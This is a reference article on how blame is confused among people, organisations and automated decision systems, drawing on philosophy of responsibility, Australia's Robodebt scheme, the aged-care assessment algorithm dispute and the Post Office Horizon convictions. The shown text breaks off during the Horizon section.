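# Over-automation, moral offloading and misplaced blame when human, organisational and automated agency are confused

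## Human, organisational and automated agency, and what it takes to be answerable

Over-automation, moral offloading and misattributed blame are failures that occur when a person, an organisation and a machine all contribute to a decision and people lose track of which of them did what. A routine benefit refusal can involve all three. Suppose a woman applies to a state agency for a disability benefit, which the statute grants to anyone too ill to hold down regular work. She fills in an online form, and a scoring program the agency bought from a supplier converts her answers into a score of 38. The agency rejects claims that score under 40. An official opens the file, sees the score, clicks to confirm and signs the refusal letter.

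The official, the agency and the program can each reasonably be said to have refused the claimant, but they are agents in different senses of the word. The official signed the refusal, but she has never seen how the program weighs the answers, and her managers allow her four minutes a file. The agency chose the threshold of 40, though nobody there chose it with this claimant in mind. The program produced the number that decided the claim, and it cannot understand what the money is for.

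*Human agency* is a person's capacity to act for reasons, understand what is at stake and answer for the act. *Organisational agency* is an organisation's capacity to form aims and act on them through its rules, roles and procedures, in ways that do not reduce to any one member. *Automated agency* is a machine's capacity to select and carry out actions towards a goal, and the term does not imply that the machine can answer for them. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing how things are and how it would have them be, and can act on its surroundings in line with both. Some robots and AI systems meet this definition, as does a thermostat on a generous reading, so calling the scoring program an agent concedes very little.

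### How an organisation can act

Philosophers have long disputed whether an organisation does anything beyond what its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces the sceptical side to Max Weber, who held that groups cannot think or form intentions, and to H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous". Peter French, a leading defender of corporate agency, replied partly by pointing out that we say some things of groups that we cannot say of an individual, such as that they disband or pass an amendment. He also argued that a corporation forms intentions through what he called its internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and powers and the rules that fix when a decision counts as the corporation's own. When the benefit agency's board adopts the threshold of 40 by the proper procedure, the agency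 has adopted it, even if half the board had private misgivings.

The point about language proves little by itself. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought such talk plainly metaphorical. In his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are determined to resist it. A better argument comes from cases in which the group's view cannot be a summary of its members' views. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes such a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial, which the law requires if the first court relied on inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the appellant to confess.

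| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two of three judges believe that an appellant should have a retrial, each on a different ground. If the court votes directly on whether to grant a retrial, he gets one. If it votes on each ground separately and then applies the law, each ground fails by two votes to one and he does not. No judge has made a mistake in logic. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit argues that any group that wants to decide by reasons faces a real choice between voting on the conclusion and voting on the premises and accepting whatever follows. Voting on conclusions keeps the group's decisions close to its members' views but can leave it with positions that contradict its own stated grounds. In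 a joint paper, List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure that treats all members alike and all the linked questions alike can guarantee the group a rational set of judgments, whatever rational views its members start from.

A group's decision can even contradict the judgment of every member, so it can't always be described as shorthand for what the members think. Suppose a panel of three hears the refused claimant's appeal, and the statute sets three conditions, all of which she must meet. Each member thinks she fails exactly one condition, but each picks a different one. Every condition then passes by two votes to one. If the panel votes on each condition separately and follows the results, it must pay her, even though all three members think she doesn't qualify.

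The procedure gives an organisation positions of its own, but that is less than a mind, and how far it makes the organisation responsible is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Matthew Baddorf's view that collectives lack consciousness and so are the wrong place to look for responsibility. The members also chose the procedure and can usually change it, so individuals still have plenty to answer for.

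Still, the dispute matters when no individual is obviously responsible for a harm. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with her bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) gives the sinking as an example of corporate harm in which no individual employee broke the law. As List recounts it, an inquiry found very bad safety standards at the operator, Townsend Thoresen, yet nobody bore legal responsibility on anything like the scale of the harm, because the law first required an individual culprit. List compares this with a freak stampede in a town centre. The pedestrians have no common procedure or aim, so there is no group agent to blame, and if no individual was careless, there is nobody to blame at all. Unlike the crowd, a ferry company or a benefit agency has common procedures and aims.

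### What responsibility requires

According to List, anyone or anything can fairly be held responsible only if it has control over its choices, the information to assess them morally (or reasonable access to it), and the capacity to make moral judgments and act on them. Most accounts of responsibility include similar conditions, though philosophers disagree about the details.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, requires that the process leading to an act be the person's own and respond to reasons. It does not require that the person could have done otherwise. The responses must form an intelligible pattern. Someone who would turn down a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but buy it at two thousand is responding to a reason, but erratically. The pattern must also include responses to some moral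 reasons. The scoring program does not respond to reasons in this way, because it responds only to the boxes on the form. If the claimant had a grave illness for which the form had no box, her score would still be 38.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as a separate requirement for responsibility. Ignorance does not always excuse. An official who could have learned from one telephone call that the program misreads a certain illness has a weaker defence than one whose employer hid the error from her.

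P. F. Strawson's work suggests a further distinction between excuses and exemptions. When we excuse someone, we accept that she owes others proper regard but find that she did not fall short on this occasion. When we exempt something, we conclude that we could never reasonably have demanded such regard from it. The official may have an excuse, but the program is exempt however serious its error.

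List sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated future robot could not meet his conditions and lose that exemption. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject this idea for any digital system. They argue that institutions can hold people to account through penalties because people cannot switch off their aversion to losing liberty, rank or income, whereas an operator can edit or delete any equivalent in a machine. The two positions differ on hypothetical future machines, but the scoring program is not answerable under either.

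Even when applied to parties who meet the conditions, "responsible" has several meanings, and much of the confusion in real cases comes from switching between them. One meaning is having caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may be blameless.

Someone is answerable when they owe reasons to a person who has a right to ask for them. Philosophers also use "answerability" in narrower senses. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) treats responsibility for the act, answerability and exposure to sanction as elements of accountability. Blameworthiness requires fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher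 Joel Feinberg in assigning blame to those who cause harm through faulty action. It adds that an institution may hold a different party accountable because that party has money, holds a senior post or can give an explanation.

Legal liability follows its own rules. In 2015 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced criminal charges against General Motors and a deferred prosecution agreement that included a $900 million forfeiture. *Corporate Criminal Minds* notes that the prosecutor answered critics who wanted individuals charged by saying that criminal intent can be hard to prove.

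Different kinds of responsibility for a single refusal can therefore fall on four parties. The official's click was the final step in causing it, and the agency's director must explain it to a tribunal. The supplier may be at fault for setting the weights carelessly, and the treasury pays the arrears.

### Three failures in one refusal

*Over-automation* means giving a machine a decision that needs judgement or legal authority, so that nobody exercises either. In the example, it begins when the agency mistakes the program for a judge. Software is fit to add up points, but the statute leaves it to judgement whether a particular woman is too ill to hold down regular work, and a total of 38 points is not enough to decide that. Nobody judges her case, because the program cannot and the official treats the score as a judgement already made.

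A person can take part in a process without changing its outcome, so the share of steps that a machine performs is a poor measure of over-automation. Loi and Spielkamp observe that a risk score which merely assists a criminal court may deserve more attention than the fully automatic translation of company news. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on earlier studies of digital government, describe discretion moving from large numbers of front-line officials to a small number of system designers and data analysts.

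*Moral offloading* means feeling or publicly claiming that a machine's part in an act reduces one's own responsibility for it. An official tells a claimant that the system turned her down, and feels less responsible for the decision. A director tells a parliamentary committee that the scoring is objective. Both may be sincere. The computer scientist and philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified this habit in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper and colleagues repeat her comparison with a shooting, in which the bullet plays an active part in the death but nobody thinks it intended to kill. However, an official who says "I relied on the score because my employer told me it was accurate" is reporting a fact about her own knowledge, and that can be a proper excuse.

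*Misattributed blame* is blame out of proportion to what the blamed party controlled and could have known. It arises when people mistake the official for the author of the decision. A newspaper finds her name on the letter, and the agency disciplines her for failing to use her discretion. Loi and Spielkamp describe a similar case, in which a public employee ranks job applicants with software unsuited to the post. She was poorly trained and has little time, and management presses her to use the software. When a rejected candidate asks for reasons, she answers truthfully, but her reasons are worthless because she does not understand what the software did. Her boss owes the candidate no explanation. Loi and Spielkamp argue that sanctioning her would not achieve accountability either.

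It would also break the traditional civil service understanding that Schmitz and Bryson describe, in which officials give up discretion and follow procedure, and in exchange carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with it. A body can also receive too little blame, as when a board that set a bad threshold is only mildly criticised.

### Other terms

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. It is older than computers, but software makes it worse, for reasons that Cooper and colleagues take from Nissenbaum. When a company writes a program, no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams build separate parts, often on top of code from outside. The finished program then exchanges data with other programs and runs on hardware that may itself be faulty. Machine learning, in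 which developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules, involves still more people. One group chooses the data, another selects the model, a third monitors it in use, and any of them may have started from a model that a different company trained for general purposes. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

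*Automation bias* is the behavioural tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a person may show it while feeling fully responsible for the result. A system is under *meaningful human control* when it responds to relevant human reasons and its acts can be traced to a person who understands it. An official who confirms a score she cannot interpret does not provide that control.

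The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, calls a human operator a *moral crumple zone* when they are blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call it *agency laundering* when someone uses a technology or process to obscure their own responsibility and forestall demands for an account.

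A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson use the term *ethics sink* for a structure in which responsibility dissipates, typically because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. There may be no responsible person to find in a gap, whereas an ethics sink can keep people from noticing that one is missing.

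### Four questions for each case

In real cases, the human, organisational and automated parties are rarely clearly separated, so this reference asks the same four questions about each case that follows. The questions are its own and do not come from any of the authors above.

1. Who set the goal and the rules?
2. Who could have known that it was going wrong?
3. Who could have stopped it?
4. Who was made to answer?

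The questions about knowing and stopping correspond to the conditions of knowledge and control. The question about goals and rules is included because much of what an organisation does happens before any particular case comes up. Who was made to answer is a matter of record and may have little to do with who should have been.

For the refused claim, the board set the threshold and the supplier set the weights. The claimant knew at once that something was wrong. The agency would have known too if it had counted how many refusals were overturned on appeal, but the official saw only a score on her screen. She could have declined to confirm that score, though this would have made her targets harder to meet, while the board could have suspended the program for everyone. The official is the person who answers when the claimant calls the phone number on the letter.

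## Robodebt and the aged-care assessment tool in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. It lasted from 2015 to late 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it.

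### Averaging a year's income

Centrelink calculated benefits each fortnight from the earnings recipients reported for that fortnight, and paid them less when they earned more. The tax office's figure was the total an employer had paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt's program spread that total evenly over the period and treated the result as the worker's actual income in each fortnight.

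Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, which is A$2,000 a fortnight. The job ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. This example uses an imaginary benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

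| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The program would claim A$5,850 (13 × A$450) from a woman who had received exactly what she was due. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for those whose work starts and stops, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

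### What the department stopped checking

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch was only a reason to start a review. An officer could ask the employer for payslips and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Staff completed about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

Robodebt took the officer out of most of this work. The department sent recipients letters asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online, and by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 a week. If someone did not reply, or could no longer find payslips from a job they had left years earlier, the program used the average and calculated a debt. The department could still have required the employer to produce the records, but it had made recipients responsible for obtaining them. A creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists, but the department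 treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt and left the recipient to disprove it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes this passage in examining a later system for penalising jobseekers.

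In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Ministers had promised refunds the year before, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the recipients' lawyers reopened the case based on evidence from the Royal Commission. The Commission had also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

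### What officials knew

Social security law tied a person's entitlement to income in particular fortnights, so a yearly average could not by itself establish an overpayment. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the Australian ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek repeated the Royal Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and said the government had accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

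Some officials had reason to doubt the scheme's legality before it began. According to the Royal Commission, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later still stated that the law did not need to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had seen an earlier document stating that it did. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask what had changed.

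More warnings followed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because rulings at that level of the tribunal were private, other recipients could not cite them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging alone was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

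Recipients also knew about the mistake, at least in their own cases. A woman who had spent six months without work knew that she had not been earning A$1,000 a fortnight. She could not have known that the department was making the same mistake with thousands of others, but the department could have found this out from its own files.

### Whether "the algorithm" explains anything

Robodebt's program did its division correctly, and a clerk following the same instructions would have reached the same false debts. Officials chose to average income, decided that a missing reply would count against the recipient, and proposed the scheme as a way to save money. A committee of Cabinet approved it for the 2015–16 budget. News reports still describe Robodebt as an automated system that calculated debts incorrectly, which is accurate but can leave the impression of a software fault.

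Automation explains part of the harm. The department could not have raised debts this quickly if an officer had needed to work on every file. The program also removed the people best placed to notice the pattern. Officers who had to telephone employers would have kept finding people who owed nothing, and some officers would have complained. Automation does not explain why the method was wrong or why the department continued after lawyers and a tribunal member had objected to it.

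Over-automation usually means that a machine takes over a decision a qualified person could properly have made. Robodebt is unusual because no officer had the authority to raise a debt from an average alone. Having an official approve the program's result at the end of the process would therefore not have made the debt lawful; somebody needed to go back to the payslips.

### Who answered for Robodebt

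Recipients were the first to be held responsible for the scheme, since they had to account for income they had never received. It took much longer to settle whether officials or ministers would be held responsible. In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body set up in 2023.

The new commission at first declined to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already aired the issues. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of people complained, and that the inspector who oversees the commission found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest. The investigation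 began in April 2025 under Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner.

On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against federal agencies, during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. According to Monash Lens, she concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful. The commission cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

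The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said there was too little admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, and that key admissions made during the investigation could not go before a criminal court. Anti-corruption commissions can force witnesses to answer questions they could refuse elsewhere, but in return prosecutors can't use the answers against them. This helps a commission find out what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone, since a prosecutor would have had to build a case from other documents and witnesses.

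The Monash Lens article objects to the commission's reasoning that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice, because any minister could then escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". The criticism has force, although the commission was deciding a narrower question than the Royal Commission had. The Royal Commission had faulted Morrison for failing to ask an obvious question, whereas the findings against Withnell and Wilson rest on deliberately misleading someone. Both conclusions about Morrison can therefore be right. If they are, a minister can fail in his duty to Cabinet and face no consequence beyond criticism.

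The National Anti-Corruption Commission also examined only events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 rather than the whole scheme. It made no recommendations, because the government had already acted on the Royal Commission's proposals for Cabinet submissions and for dealing with the Ombudsman. Two other Royal Commission proposals concerned automated decisions in general. Proposal 17.1 was for a legal framework with plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and proposal 17.2 was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither the framework nor the body was in place when the government automated part of aged care.

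### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, a national program that pays for services such as nursing and cleaning for older people living at home, began on 1 November 2025 alongside a new Aged Care Act. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, published in April 2026, gives the funding as A$10,731 a year at level 1 and A$78,106 at level 8. An error of one level can cost someone A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

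The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describe the funding algorithm's three steps. The algorithm first identifies what a person can do unaided, then how far they already have help with the rest, and finally adjusts for complications that make them harder to support than others with similar abilities and help. After the algorithm produces a level, a second person, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision under the Act.

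On 31 October 2025, the day before the program began, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing issued a new manual that restricted when assessors could override the algorithm's result. They could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services. For continuing support at home, they had to accept the algorithm's level, so if it produced a level 5, they could not recommend a level 6. The department prepared answers for staff who might object, and one of the anticipated questions began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

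Robodebt had largely eliminated human involvement, whereas two people handle every application for Support at Home and one of them signs the decision. An assessor may have decades of nursing experience and have just spent an hour with the applicant at home. She can use what she knows to answer the tool's questions, but she can't correct the level it produces.

Officials justified the ban on overrides by citing rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which defines the criteria for each level and, in their view, does not allow assessors to choose a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overrides and that the ban appears only in guidance. But a rule that fixes exactly who belongs at each level can exclude discretion without mentioning it. The Ombudsman later agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result.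 If that is right, withdrawing the guidance would not be enough to let assessors use their judgement again.

### The case for a fixed result

The department argued that people with similar needs should receive similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument because assessors differ in generosity and the budget is limited, so a lenient assessor in one town may lengthen the wait for someone in another. As of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who wants tighter controls on automated decisions, accepts that automation can apply routine rules faster and more consistently than people can.

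Consistent assessments are only valuable if they assign roughly the right level of support. If an algorithm underestimates the needs of people with a certain illness, it will do so for all of them, and an assessor who notices the error cannot correct it. The department also continued to trust the same assessors to override the tool when recommending residential care.

To show that the levels were sound, the department told staff that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments in a three-month pilot in 2023. The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for purpose, and the firm mainly considered a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. In its review, among the papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the firm treated the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker as an important consideration.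 It did not assess whether the system would work well enough to remove that person, which it considered out of scope. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect anyone's funding.

The data had gaps as well. Assessors rarely tested participants' memory and thinking in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. They used each of three other questionnaires, two on incontinence and one on depression, with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, though Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for them.

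A better test would compare the tool's levels with the care people later needed and how well they fared. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts had instead used the answers to the questions to estimate how much support each person would need. The tool also combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own errors. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

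### Complaints and blame

By April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment, roughly one in a hundred at the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 assessments a year. This could mean that most results were acceptable, or that frail people given no explanation of their score did not know what to challenge or lacked the energy to try. Applicants had 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. If the reviewer was bound by the same criteria, a review could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire but would do little for someone whose answers were right but whose level was too low.

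The other evidence of error is mainly individual cases. Aged Care Insite reported that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has collected more than 150 examples of results it considers wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such cases can reveal a fault but do not show how common it is. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and rising prices, among the reasons older people were declining faster and missing the chance to stay at home.

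When national newspapers reported the complaints, a department spokesperson replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and that assessors still used their clinical judgement to complete the questionnaire. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* interprets this as an attempt to shift the blame. That goes slightly beyond what the spokesperson said, which did not accuse any assessor of a mistake but did direct attention to the only part of the process that assessors controlled. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that an assessor can enter the right information and still get the wrong result.

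Assessors could easily become a moral crumple zone, because families met them in person but never met the officials who wrote the rules. The system still let assessors override a result and give a reason, but the department planned to monitor overrides through its contracts with the assessors' employers. It promised a supportive and educational response to overrides that broke the guidance. Assessors who thought a result was dangerous could therefore either override it against the guidance and involve their employer, or pass it on despite their concerns.

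### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He also concluded that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission.

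Anderson criticised how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people had received a wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his remark that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, summarising coverage in the *Guardian*, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. That failure weakens the department's defence of the tool, because the defence depends on skilled people answering the tool's questions.

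Anderson found that the department had given a misleading impression of how thoroughly it had tested and consulted on the system. The department cited the 22,000 trials and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm, but the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Families and assessors had been reporting problems for months, so the department could have known something was wrong without commissioning new research.

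Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. In an email written a year earlier and released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an official said the algorithm was "not a black box model" because independent experts could examine it. The official also noted that the published rules left out the equations for the third step. Both descriptions are fair, because the calculation is simple enough for an expert to check, but for almost a year people outside the department did not have all of it. Officials published more on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

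His ten recommendations included changing the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without agreeing to it and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### The override bill and the minister's alternative

The Senate had already voted for such a change on 2 July 2026, when it passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock had sponsored the bill together. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the tool's result if she believed it understated someone's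 needs or priority.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, claimed that the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls the figures unsubstantiated. Some increase in cost is easier to accept, because the bill provides for corrections in the applicant's favour and each one would cost money. Higher spending could also mean that the tool had been saving money by giving people too little.

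Rae proposed a different remedy on the morning of the vote. A delegate who doubted a result could refer it to the head of the department, who would have discretion to change it. He expected this to help a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not capture well. The decision would move from someone close to the applicant to someone who had never met her, although central control would make it easier to treat applicants consistently. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

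The override bill still needs to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In August the Senate went further and agreed to a motion to scrap automated assessments, but the motion does not change the law. The Australian Greens celebrated the motion in *Labor humiliation*. In November 2026 a Senate committee again asked the government to legislate for overrides at the point of assessment, Head Topics reported.

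For now, the department and its ministers set the goal and control the rules. Parliament can stop the system by changing the law, and the government can stop it by changing the rules. Delegates can return a questionnaire that contains errors, but they cannot change a level that follows correctly from the answers. The department has had to answer to the Ombudsman and the Senate, while assessors answer to families.

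### Bills on automated decisions in general

Australia has no general equivalent of the European rules on human review of automated decisions. On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a private member's bill to create one, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would apply across the federal government and put recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 into effect. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, its main requirements are that agencies disclose where they use automation, give people a quick route to review and, for high-risk decisions, have a human supervise the process with the power to override the result.

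*Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, defines automation to include technology that assists a human decision as well as technology that makes one. A narrower definition might exclude the aged care tool, because a delegate formally makes each decision.

The bill has little chance of passing without government support. Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reported that the government was unlikely to back it while the Attorney-General's Department worked on its own framework. Public consultation on that framework closed in January 2025. On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt. It called for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent regulator. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham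 gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the warning, noted that the department had not yet given a date for a draft and that Chaney's bill was still before the House.

Meanwhile, the government was preparing to automate more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Butler's *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* announced the passage of the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes a provision that would permit automation even where a decision involves "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". The article covers the bill as proposed, and senators may have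 amended this wording before the final vote.

If the provision survived, it differs from the aged care rules, which try to remove judgement from the funding decision by fixing criteria that a program can apply. The disability provision would leave judgement in the law and let a program stand in for the person exercising it. Statutes often grant support only if an official "is satisfied" that a condition is met, which normally means that somebody has considered the evidence and been persuaded. A program can approve or refuse support without anyone forming a view, so if an applicant asked why the official was not satisfied, there would be no official's view to explain.

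## The Post Office Horizon convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted about 1,000 people who ran or worked in post offices after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The convictions were mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* takes the figure from the public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison. As with Robodebt, an organisation treated a calculated figure as a debt and left the person said to owe it to disprove it.

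### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Subpostmasters, who run most British post offices, are self-employed and work under contract to the government-owned company Post Office Limited. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by ICL, a British firm that belonged to Fujitsu of Japan and later took the Fujitsu name. Staff entered every stamp sold, pension paid and deposit taken, and Horizon kept a running total of the cash that should be in the branch. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash. If the count was lower than Horizon's total, the branch had a shortfall.

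A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen cash or given a customer too much change, or that Horizon's figure was too high. In 2015 a subpostmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland took £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch and scanned it in. The screen did not clear, so she kept pressing enter, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It ended up showing £32,000 received, an apparent loss of £24,000. She could work out what had happened because she had receipts for the repeated entries. Someone who discovered the gap only at the end of the month would have had much less evidence of the cause. Fujitsu later found more than a hundred similar incidents going back to 2010.

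The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses their assistants caused. On a literal reading, this covers only real losses caused by someone at the branch. The Post Office applied it to any shortfall that a subpostmaster could not explain.

Until 2005, subpostmasters could move a disputed sum into a suspense account during an investigation. The Post Office then withdrew that option. Horizon let them pay at once or accept the sum as a debt to settle later, but it had no button for disputing the figure. To do that, they had to telephone a helpline. They also had to close one accounting period before they could trade in the next. If they could not pay and did not want to accept the debt, the way to keep the branch open was to declare that the cash was there.

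### The conviction of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Small shortfalls appeared while a Post Office trainer was still working beside her, and the trainer told her that small differences were normal. As the shortfalls grew, Misra called the helpline, made up the losses with takings from her shop and money borrowed from relatives, and dismissed employees she suspected of stealing. Her suspicion was reasonable, because people were the only part of the system she could watch. She could print a list of her branch's transactions, but she couldn't see Fujitsu's fault reports or tell whether its engineers had added transactions to a branch's accounts from outside. The Post Office denied for years that they could do this.

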